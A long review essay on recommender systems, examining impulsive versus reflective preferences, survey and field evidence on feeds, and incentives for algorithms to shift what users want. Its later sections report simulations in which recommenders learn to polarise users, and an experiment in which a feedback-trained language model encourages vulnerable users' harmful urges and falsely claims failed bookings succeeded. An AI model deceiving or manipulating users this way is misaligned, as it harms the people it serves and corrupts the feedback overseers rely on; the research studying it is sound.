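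The best recommendation changes if she is meant to be revising for an exam. Suppose revision has an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 3, for a score of 4.5. The science video would keep her from revising but the documentary would not, so recommending the documentary leaves her with an enrichment of 9.

Anwar and colleagues prove that, if the platform knows all these quantities except which outside option is currently available, the best policy is to recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment in each round. This expectation accounts for the chance that the user will turn the item down and what she would do instead. In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, the policy beat ranking by enrichment, temptation, ratings or clicks.

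The simulations also give some support to engagement-driven ranking. When the platform's items were on average more enriching than the alternatives, ranking by clicks served users better than ranking by ratings or even by enrichment, because it kept users away from those worse alternatives. For example, cat videos can benefit a gambler if they keep him from gambling. When the alternatives were more enriching, ranking by clicks drew users away from them.

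A real platform would have to estimate enrichment and temptation. Anwar and colleagues do this by comparing ratings with choices, assuming that people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it. That assumption is plausible, but someone may give *Lawrence of Arabia* five stars because she would like to be a person who enjoys it, and the method would count her self-image as enrichment. The platform would also have to ask people how worthwhile their other activities are. A further test used real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but the researchers simulated the choices and assumed that ratings reflected enrichment alone. The method has therefore worked for users who behave as the model assumes, but nobody has yet shown that real users behave this way. Anwar and colleagues also expect it to suit services such as YouTube and Netflix better than social media feeds,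 where people see nearly everything the platform recommends.

### Return visits as evidence

People decide whether to come back after the video has ended, when its immediate pull has weakened. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a return shows only that a visit is worth something, since a user who gains 1 and a user who gains 10 both keep coming. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to learn more from the timing of visits. All four researchers work at Meta. Their idea is that a worthwhile visit makes people likelier to return for a long time afterwards, while the effect of a merely gripping one soon wears off. They write the rate at which a user visits as

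> λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

λ(t) is the visiting rate at time t, not the weight in the previous model, and μ is the user's basic rate. The sum runs over her earlier visits, and s is the time since each one. α₁ depends on how moreish the items in that visit were for her, and α₂ on how useful they were. β₁ and β₂ are the rates at which the impulsive and useful effects fade, and the model assumes that the impulsive effect fades faster. In most of the simulations β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, so after one unit of time less than 2 percent of the impulsive effect remains, compared with 37 percent of the useful one.

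Agarwal and colleagues prove that a platform with enough data can separate the two effects and then rank items by usefulness alone. The proof requires that the effects fade at different speeds and that the platform already knows the relevant features of each item. The items shown must also vary enough and must not depend on when the user visited before. That last condition is hard to meet because real recommenders keep adjusting to each visit.

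Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on data generated from their own model. The method recovered the user's preferences well unless the effects of moreish and useful content on return visits faded at the same speed. In that case, its estimates of what the user found moreish and useful were badly wrong. Habits could cause this problem in practice. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) applies an economic theory in which past viewing builds up an "addictive stock". If moreish videos create a lasting habit, the method could wrongly attribute the resulting return visits to usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addiction out of their model. They also warn against simply maximising the number of daily users, since a platform could do that with content moreish enough to keep people coming back.

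A platform may also learn less from return visits than it seems, because they are correlated with long sessions. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, compared sessions on Pinterest, a platform for finding and saving images. Users typically came back about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions of more than five minutes than after shorter ones, and the pattern held at all nine cut-offs, from 2 to 38 minutes. This doesn't show that longer sessions cause earlier returns, since keen users may both stay longer and return sooner.

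People's actions during a session were more informative. Occasional users who saved images and explored related ones in depth were more likely to become regular users. Clicking and browsing lightly across many topics predicted that they were less likely to, once the researchers had adjusted for how much each person had seen. A platform can therefore distinguish some kinds of engagement by what follows them, but in this study what followed was more use of Pinterest, which people may or may not have been glad of.

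### Is the reflective self the real one?

Kleinberg and colleagues state that they treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones. Whether longer sessions are good for a user can depend on this assumption. The user in the third row of the table watches four unwanted items in an average visit and ends up with a utility of 1. If each of those items gives her pleasure worth 0.8, and we count that pleasure, her utility is 4.2. If the pleasure is worth more than 1 per item, longer sessions are better for her and the platform was right to lengthen them. Someone who counts this pleasure can still accept that session length does not reveal whether a user is in conflict with herself, but they reject the claim that the conflict makes her visit a bad one.

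Anwar and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by arguing that any recommender has to serve one self or the other. They suggest letting users choose at the outset between their system and an engagement-driven one, and predict that users would always choose theirs. But they assume that the reflective self makes the choice. If the late-night shopper had to choose at half past midnight, with a discounted coat on the screen, she might choose differently. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, studies how users could steer an engagement-driven algorithm but, like Anwar and colleagues, treats the reflective self's interests as the user's true interests.

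Economists who try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly face a similar objection. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this approach preference purification. They argue that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that it assumes the inner agent is rational without explaining its psychology. The criticism fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model quite well. The model's reflective self predicts every visit accurately and never wants anything for a bad reason, but a real person may reflect while anxious or ashamed. She may also overestimate W because she imagines that without the app she would be reading a novel.

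*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends preference purification without assuming an inner agent who reasons perfectly. It appeals instead to structural rationality, which philosophers usually understand as coherence among a person's attitudes. On this approach, the late-night shopper's resolution could carry authority because it fits her budget, her dislike of waste and what she has told her friends, while her midnight desire for a coat clashes with all three. But she could also remove the clash by giving up the resolution and deciding that she likes spending her money on coats. Coherence alone does not determine whether she should keep the resolution or give it up, and a platform would have to ask her to find out which she would choose.

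## Do people get recommendations they would reject on reflection?

The models of impulse and reflection explain how a feed could diverge from what its users want, but not how far real feeds have diverged. Researchers have studied this by asking people about the posts in their own feeds, building recommenders designed to show what people wish they read, and offering people ways to restrain themselves. The answers depend on the kind of content and on how the question is asked.

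### What people say about the posts they see

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025) audited Twitter, now X, in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets in the engagement-based ranking and hid them until the survey began. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw the two sets shuffled together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

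On average, readers preferred the engagement-ranked tweets, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the engagement feed would be rated higher than a random tweet from the chronological feed about 52 times in 100. For political tweets, readers preferred the chronological feed's selection by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets in the engagement feed expressed much more anger than those in the chronological feed, and they made readers angrier too. Across all tweets, readers of the engagement feed reported more anger, sadness and anxiety, but also more happiness.

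Engagement ranking was barely better than a chronological feed at giving people what they said they wanted, although in Twitter's own earlier experiments people spent more time on the platform with it than without it. People objected to its political choices but did not reject its choices overall.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and people do not normally stop to judge each tweet. The comparison may also leave out part of the algorithm's effect, because people often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and a chronological feed therefore partly reflects earlier recommendations.

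A later study found a mismatch between X's feed algorithm and users' broader values. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants filled in a standard questionnaire covering 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and let the researchers collect their feeds. Posts from accounts they followed tended to reflect their values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with those values.

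The researchers trace much of this to replies. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), replies made up only 6.8 percent of participants' interactions, but they seemed to influence the algorithm more than likes did. People often replied to posts they objected to. The weights that X published in August 2026 fit this explanation, since a reply counts ten times as much as a like. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed that angry replies had led people to see more such content. He said the company had since raised the weight of predicted replies to friends' posts fifteenfold, which cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude.

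The study was observational, and a clash between a person's values and those in a post is weaker evidence than the person rejecting the post. Someone who values tolerance may want to read intolerant posts so that she can argue with them. She might also think, after an evening of arguing, that she would rather have read something else, but the inventory of values does not measure this.

### Recommendations aimed at an ideal

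Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested the effects of recommending what people wish they wanted to read. They first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They used the answers to train one model to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones. The two models tended to recommend different articles. For example, the ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual-preference model was more likely to recommend a story about a celebrity paternity scandal.

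In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles and then received one recommendation, chosen by one of the models or at random. They could accept it or get a random article instead. Either way, they then had to read the recommended article and say what they thought of it. Both models beat random selection on every measure. The main comparison between the models covered the 2,504 people for whom the two would have picked different articles.

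| Measure | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the recommendation | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed the article | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

All rows except the first use a seven-point scale. Participants enjoyed the gossip more but felt that the finance tips had done them more good. They were also willing to pay about 19 percent more per month for the service that aimed at their ideals.

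The experiment randomly assigned people to a recommender, so the difference in recommendations caused the difference in reactions. But the benefits were modest. Even the ideal recommendations scored just under the middle of the scale for leaving people better off. Each person also saw only one article, which they had to read. In a real feed they could scroll past the finance tips, and the problem that Anwar and colleagues describe would return, because a worthwhile item does no good if the user leaves for something worse. Khambatta and colleagues found no significant difference in results between people who had accepted the recommendation and people who had not.

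*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), a smaller study, began with a survey of Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they would like in an ideal feed. The researchers recorded a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but then gave that category one coin or none. They interviewed 20 people who showed this gap.

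In the interview, each participant picked a fictional user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, and arranged a feed for that person from 15 real Facebook posts. The researchers compared this feed with one that ranked the same posts by their original engagement. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed less than randomly ordered feeds did, so participants must have tended to lower or remove the posts with the most engagement. They favoured accuracy and a balance of viewpoints, and most were more satisfied with their own feeds.

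This result is striking, but it has three limitations. The researchers left out four people who showed no gap, because they wanted to understand the gap rather than measure how common it is. The engagement feed was the same for everyone, so the study doesn't show how participants would have judged a feed personalised to their tastes. Four of the 20 participants also arranged their feeds much as an engagement algorithm would. Two did so on purpose, thinking as a company would, while the other two wanted a trustworthy feed but did not know which sources to trust.

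### Limits people set on themselves

The late-night shopper could back up her resolution by setting a limit on her shopping app at noon, before the temptation starts. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested how many people would set similar limits on social media. In 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

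A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set a daily limit for each of these. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not override it on the spot. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 78 percent of the group set limits tight enough to constrain them and kept using them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group's use averaged 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, less than that of people without the feature. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

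A separate random group received $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their social media use over three weeks, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than participants who weren't offered the payments in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the following three weeks. This suggests that using social media today makes people want more of it later. 24 percent of participants valued the scheme more than an equivalent fixed sum, apparently because they wanted to give themselves a reason to cut down.

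Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, amplified by habit, account for 31 percent of participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day. This figure is less certain than the 22 minutes because it depends on assumptions about how habits build up and fade. The effect also varied widely between people. According to a later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. About 42 percent of participants had said at the start that they did not want to change how much they used their phones.

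The researchers recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, so people worried about their screen time may have been more likely to join. The surveys also guided participants to set limits that matched the screen time they called ideal, and Allcott and colleagues expect the limit-setting feature alone would have had a smaller effect. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos had spread to so many platforms. Because it measured time rather than content, its results don't show whether people wanted less of everything or only less of what the algorithm chose.

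### How far to trust what people say

Much of this evidence relies on people's answers, which can reflect how they would like to be seen. People may also be wrong about what they will be glad to have read.

People make plans they don't carry out. Anwar and colleagues cite a study in which customers of the DVD rental service Quickflix watched films in a different order from the one in which they had queued them. But an unwatched film is as ambiguous as the late-night shopper's taps, since the customer may never have wanted to see it or may have kept choosing something easier.

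The participants in the Twitter audit do not seem to have answered mainly to look respectable. Milli and colleagues took the twenty or so tweets that each person had judged and built a new timeline from the ten that the person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the person's political opponents and less hostility towards the person's own side. Hostility towards the opponents stayed about the same. People who wanted to look respectable would presumably have asked for a civil feed that was fair to both sides.

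By contrast, the feeds that Kim and colleagues' participants designed mixed left and right about as much as the engagement feed did. One person put Fox News next to CNN so that the reader would not get only one kind of content. The difference may come from the task. Kim and colleagues asked people to design a feed for someone else, partly to relieve them of the pressure to look good, while Milli and colleagues asked people about their own feeds. Many people may want balance for the public but agreement for themselves. The choice of posts could also have mattered, since Milli and colleagues had only about twenty tweets per person, few of which may have been civil tweets from the other side. Either way, anyone who ranks by stated preferences has to decide which question to ask, and that choice will affect how much disagreement people see.

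People also know less about why they make their choices than they think. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's feed of popular posts and asked them to select posts they would like to read more about. The researchers rotated the posts so that different people saw the same post in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of being selected by about 40 percent, yet people rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choices.

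This finding is a reason to doubt people's explanations of why they clicked, but also to doubt that clicks show what they prefer. Position affected which posts people selected, but had no significant effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought a post was. A platform that treats selections as preferences without correcting for position therefore risks mistaking the effects of its own ranking for its users' taste.

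Whether stated preferences predict later satisfaction depends on what counts as satisfaction. In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, people felt that articles chosen using their predicted ideal preferences left them better off, but they enjoyed articles chosen using their predicted actual preferences more. Self-image could have inflated the first result, just as it can inflate film ratings. The researchers questioned people only right after they had read the articles. It would be more convincing to check a month later whether they had opened a savings account or remembered the article.

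The extra money that people offered for the service is not conclusive evidence, because people are poor at judging what a recommender is worth to them. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, had people choose between two algorithms in a laboratory-style task and estimated how much better one served them. They were willing to pay for the better one, but each additional dollar of estimated gain raised the amount they would pay by only 15 cents. This suggests that people can often tell which recommender suits them better, but not how much better it is.

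People's use of the screen-time limits comes fairly close to a considered preference, because they made the decision in advance and kept to it after finding out what it was like. Just under a quarter of participants had expressed interest in limiting their apps at the start of that study, but most did so when they were offered a good tool. They gave up money for it, lived with the results for weeks and could have loosened the limits for the next day at any time. Some may have wanted to please the researchers, but that motive would probably have faded, and the effect of the limits declined only slightly. An answer to a survey question about a single tweet has no such support, and is better treated as one more imperfect signal alongside the clicks.

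### Regret, harm and manipulation

Someone can wish she had spent less time on an app and still be better off for having it. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user watches four unwanted items in an average visit and still gains overall.

Allcott and colleagues find something similar on a larger scale. They estimate that self-control problems cost the average participant $4.62 over three weeks, compared with using social media as much as they would like. That would come to about $20 billion a year for all American social media users. By their account, however, Americans gain between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year from having an individual platform rather than not having it, after subtracting what they give up to use it.

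Harm to well-being is similarly hard to infer from overuse. People paid to cut down scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being. The gain came mainly from better concentration and less distraction, while happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. The screen-time limits raised the index by 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Since people cut down for at most six weeks before the last survey, the study could have missed slower effects. The participants were also adults, with an average age of 34, so the results are weak evidence about children.

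Experiments that change the feed rather than the time spent on it have not found large effects on well-being either. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement with the platform by 0.14 standard deviations, but switching in either direction had no significant effect on subjective well-being. A question about life satisfaction is a crude way to judge a feed, though, because a user could find half her feed a waste of time without becoming measurably less content with her life.

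Effects on momentary feelings are easier to detect. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports a ten-day experiment in which researchers raised or lowered the amount of hostile, anti-democratic political content in the X feeds of 1,256 people. Seeing more of it immediately made people sadder and angrier, but the changes had no significant effect on how often they reposted or liked things. On this evidence, a platform could spare people some distress without losing much engagement. However, some of them may have thought the distress worthwhile, as people who read about wars do, and the experiment did not measure whether they would have chosen to see the posts.

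In the largest of these field experiments, alternative rankings designed to reduce political polarisation did not improve people's well-being. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five such rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit. The analysis covered 9,386 people who kept a browser extension installed for at least a week during the six-month study, which ran around the 2024 American election. Polarisation fell slightly, by 0.03 standard deviations, but people reported more negative experiences on social media. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X.

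The researchers do not know why X differed. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford speculates that X's usual feed had become so infuriating that people found the alternatives a relief and stayed longer. None of the five rankings tried to follow each user's stated preferences, so the disappointing results are stronger evidence against the idea that any gentler feed will please people than against asking people what they want.

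Manipulation is a further question, because it concerns how a platform influences people as well as how they fare. Participants in the screen-time study also reported self-control problems with exercise, diet and saving for retirement, and people can have such problems without being manipulated. The screen-time limits show that many people use social media more than they want to, but the experiment did not vary the ranking, so it cannot show how much of that overuse the ranking causes. The Twitter audit did compare rankings. Its results are what one would expect if engagement ranking exploited impulsive reactions to political anger, but also if the platform honestly mistook angry replies for interest.

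Evidence about what a company knew can help to tell these apart. If angry replies bring people more of what angers them and nobody at the company has noticed, the company has misread its users. If it has noticed and still leaves the ranking unchanged, it has made a choice. Bier's statement shows that X knew about the effect of angry replies at some point before it changed the weights, but not how long it knew or why it waited. Even a long delay would not settle whether X manipulated anyone, because some accounts of manipulation require an intention to exploit a weakness, while others require only carelessness about users' reasons.

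## Do recommenders have an incentive to change what people want?

A shopping app can sell the late-night shopper more coats by showing them after midnight, when she finds them hardest to resist. That exploits a weakness she already has. The app could also show her flash sales for so many months that she comes to love hunting for bargains and gives up her resolution. She would then tap at noon as well as at midnight, and her taps would be easier to predict. A change like this in what she wants, caused by the app's recommendations, is called a preference shift.

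An app that followed her considered preferences would have no reason to undo such a shift, because she might now endorse her shopping even on calm reflection. Whether the change was legitimate is a separate question from whether the app had an incentive to cause it. In the technical sense, a recommender has an incentive to change its users whenever doing so would raise the score it is trained to maximise, whatever anyone at the company intends.

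### Why looking ahead matters

In an invented example, a user taps on 40 percent of the cookery videos she sees and 30 percent of the celebrity gossip videos. Each gossip video raises her chance of tapping on the next one by 5 percentage points, while cookery videos don't change her tastes. A system that maximises only the next tap always shows her cookery and gets an average of 4 taps from ten videos. A system that maximises taps over all ten shows her gossip from the start. Her chance of tapping rises from 30 percent on the first video to 75 percent on the tenth, for an average total of 5.25 taps. The gossip strategy gets fewer taps on average at first, but its total equals that of the cookery strategy after five videos and is higher from then on.

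Reinforcement learning is the usual method for finding strategies like this. It trains a policy, which is a rule for choosing what to show next given what has happened so far, to maximise

> E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the expected value, rₜ is the reward at step t, such as a tap, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and researchers call the system myopic. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes long-term optimisation as a growing trend and cites work on it by YouTube and Meta.

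*A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) recommends rewarding recommenders for long-term value because short-term optimisation may exploit passing impulses. That is a good reason for companies to make the change, but it also gives the system an incentive to alter users' preferences if doing so brings more reward later. Measuring something better than taps would not remove this incentive, since a system rewarded for reported satisfaction could still gain by making people easier to satisfy.

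### Hidden incentives and user tampering

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, gave an early formal account of the problem. They point out that a recommender can predict clicks more accurately by getting better at prediction or by making its users easier to predict. They call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would improve performance, and "hidden" if the system would not learn the behaviour however long it trained. In the example above, the incentive to promote gossip is present for both systems but hidden from the myopic one.

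Their experiments show that hidden incentives may start to affect a learner's behaviour. In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting raises its score by half a point in the current round but lowers it by a full point in the next. A learner that considers only the current round should therefore always defect, and simple learning algorithms nearly always did. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though each was still trained on the current round alone. Copies that happened to cooperate scored better over time, so the outer loop kept them.

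A company may be running an outer loop of this kind if it A/B tests versions of its recommender and keeps whichever retains the most users. It could end up selecting a version that shifts people's tastes, even if every version predicts only the next tap.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that seeing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and that people who dislike what they see visit less. Adding the outer loop made predictions more accurate, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. The researchers tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between groups of users, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

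Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe the incentive as a causal chain. A recommendation changes the user's preferences, the changed preferences affect her later clicks, and those clicks produce reward. They say that a system exploits user tampering if it would have learned to recommend something different had recommendations not affected preferences.

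To see whether a standard algorithm would do this, they simulated users who each received 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. Seeing an article from the opposing side made left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on articles from their own side. The algorithm learned to start by showing left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing articles, to identify their politics. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which pushed them further left. In the second half of the session, it showed them left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users and gave centrists what they liked.

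Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, basing it loosely on research into exposure to opposing views. The simulation shows that an algorithm can learn to exploit such an effect, but not how strong the effect is in real people. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. They find this worrying because the algorithm settled on polarising users each time they retrained it, even though less manipulative policies could do about as well. The similar rewards also suggest that a company in this position would lose little by ruling out manipulative strategies.

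### Drift without an incentive

A myopic recommender has no direct incentive to change anyone, but it can do so by accident. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's interest in an item by a number μ, and in their simulations she clicks on it with probability

> 1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

For a typical self-reinforcing item, her interest rises a little each time she clicks on it and falls by the same amount each time she ignores it. If μ starts at 0.5, she clicks 62 percent of the time and her interest tends to rise, while if it starts at −0.5, she clicks 38 percent of the time and her interest tends to fall, so mild preferences turn into strong ones. The researchers call this degeneration and prove that, under fairly general conditions, interest in an item that keeps appearing will eventually move arbitrarily far from its starting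 point.

Better predictions can speed up this degeneration. A recommender that knew the user's current interests perfectly and always showed her favourites caused it faster than ones that were still learning. Even random recommendations caused it, though slowly. Exploration, which means showing items the recommender is less certain about, can slow the degeneration but can also uncover the items that shift her interests most. The surest remedy in the model is to limit how often each item or topic appears, which requires a steady supply of new ones.

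A user's interests drift lastingly in one direction only if clicking on a topic strengthens their interest in it. Someone who tires of a topic after the tenth video would not drift this way. But where clicks do strengthen interest, keeping a recommender myopic will not be enough to prevent the drift.

### Predicting and penalising preference shifts

Carroll and colleagues propose that, before deploying a recommender, companies estimate how it will change its users and train it to avoid changes they have no reason to trust. This requires a model of how preferences develop, which the researchers learn from records of the lists people saw and what they chose.

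Preferences never appear in the records, so the model has to infer them. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates how likely each possible set of preferences is. An assumed choice rule then converts these estimates into a prediction of what she will pick from the next list:

> Pr(choice | list, history) = Σ Pr(choice | preferences, list) × Pr(preferences | history)

The sum is over all the preferences she might have. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices people made. To test a recommender that nobody has used yet, the researchers let it pick a list. They then draw a likely choice from the model, add the list and the choice to the user's history, and repeat. The choice rule is a substantial assumption, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result on inferring preferences from behaviour shows that some such assumption is unavoidable.

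The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. Each user's preference was a direction on a circle, initially at around 130 degrees. Users gradually adopted preferences that the feed seemed likely to satisfy, an idea taken from an economic theory of how people choose their own preferences. The researchers also made users choose more predictably in some parts of the circle, so that a recommender could gain engagement by moving them there. A recommender trained with reinforcement learning moved nearly all users to one region, and a myopic recommender had a similar but weaker effect. When recommendations were random, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

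Carroll and colleagues decide which preference changes to discourage by choosing "safe shifts" that they trust and treating large departures from them as suspect, so they don't have to define a bad change. One baseline is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences she would have developed with random recommendations, which they call her natural preference shift. Ideally, this second baseline would describe how she would change if she could see and consider everything available, and random recommendations are a rough substitute for that.

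The value of an item to a user is xₜ·uₜ, where xₜ describes the item she chose at step t and uₜ her preferences at that time. The dot combines the two lists of numbers into a score, as in the earlier coat example. The distance between the shift a recommender causes and a safe one is

> D = Σ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜ(safe)]

D is how much more she values her choices with the preferences she has acquired than she would with the safe ones. If she now values a gossip video at 8 but would have valued it at 3 with her initial preferences, that video adds 5 to D.

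Subtracting a penalty for each distance from engagement, and rescaling, gives the training objective:

> Objective = Σ E[xₜ·uₜ + ν₁ xₜ·u₀ + ν₂ xₜ·uₜ(random)]

Here u₀ stands for her initial preferences and uₜ(random) for those she would have had with random recommendations. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much each of these baselines counts, and both were 1 in the experiments. Each choice's score is therefore the sum of its values under her current preferences, her initial preferences and those she would have had with random recommendations. If the gossip video has values of 8, 3 and 4 under these preferences, it scores 15. A cookery video with a value of 6 under all three scores 18, so it ranks higher, although engagement alone would favour the gossip video.

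The table shows the average results over a simulated session.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value with initial preferences | Value with natural shifts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Long-term optimisation without a penalty produced the most engagement, but users' choices had no value when judged by their initial preferences. With the penalty, the choices did have value by that measure, but engagement fell by 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would agree. Engagement under the penalised long-term system was only 8 percent lower than under the ordinary myopic recommender.

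These results used the simulated users' true dynamics. A company would have to rely on the learned model, so the researchers also trained recommenders on that. The penalised long-term system still had a far higher true total than the unpenalised one, 15.52 compared with 3.36. The learned model ranked the two correctly, but it put the unpenalised system's total at 7.17, more than twice its true value, which made that system look much safer than it was.

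Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and that real preferences also depend on people's beliefs about the world. The baselines are also open to dispute. Someone who discovers opera through her feed departs from both baselines, and so does someone who comes to prefer gossip. A random selection from a real catalogue isn't neutral either, since it reflects whatever people happen to upload.

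Later work has kept the idea of a baseline but has not settled which one to use. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far a system may move a person's preferences, both in total from a baseline and in a single step. It lets the baseline depend on culture and on the person's stage of development. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight possible objectives for systems that can influence what people want. Each either may allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

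### Assistants that learn whom to exploit

A conversational recommender can tailor its wording as well as its choice of items. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

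In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but some gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged their urges. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details in their descriptions. It encouraged their urges but still gave the other users appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the descriptions did not say the vulnerable users were gullible.

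The booking assistant is closer to a recommender. Its booking tool kept failing, and users gave poor ratings when it admitted this, so it learned to claim falsely that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying but started talking people out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

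Adding ordinary safety examples barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on those tests.

These models learned from conversations of only one or two steps. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and did not make them noticeably more harmful. The therapy results therefore show a system finding and exploiting weaknesses people already had, without needing a long-term plan to change anyone. Another setting, in which users asked for advice because they were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, came closer to changing what people wanted. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks because users who went ahead rated the rest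 of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic.

A shopping assistant trained on ratings could have a similar incentive. At half past midnight, the late-night shopper may well give a thumbs-up when the assistant says a good coat is an investment, and a thumbs-down when it reminds her of her resolution. Even if most customers preferred honest advice, the assistant could learn to give it to them and still flatter her. The experiment shows that an assistant could find such customers even if they were rare, but because it involved no real users, it can't show how common they are.

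### What has happened on real feeds

There is much less evidence from deployed systems. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a real feedback loop found in a randomised experiment. In 2022, a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users tried to encourage people to go to bed. It recorded 28 celebrities telling viewers that it was late, and between 1 and 5 a.m. it made these clips more likely to appear in some users' feeds. The boost stopped once a user had been shown one.

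Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and overall use by 2.18 percent during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for weeks afterwards. The researchers explain that the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. When those people responded to the clips, the recommender learned this and showed them more celebrity content.

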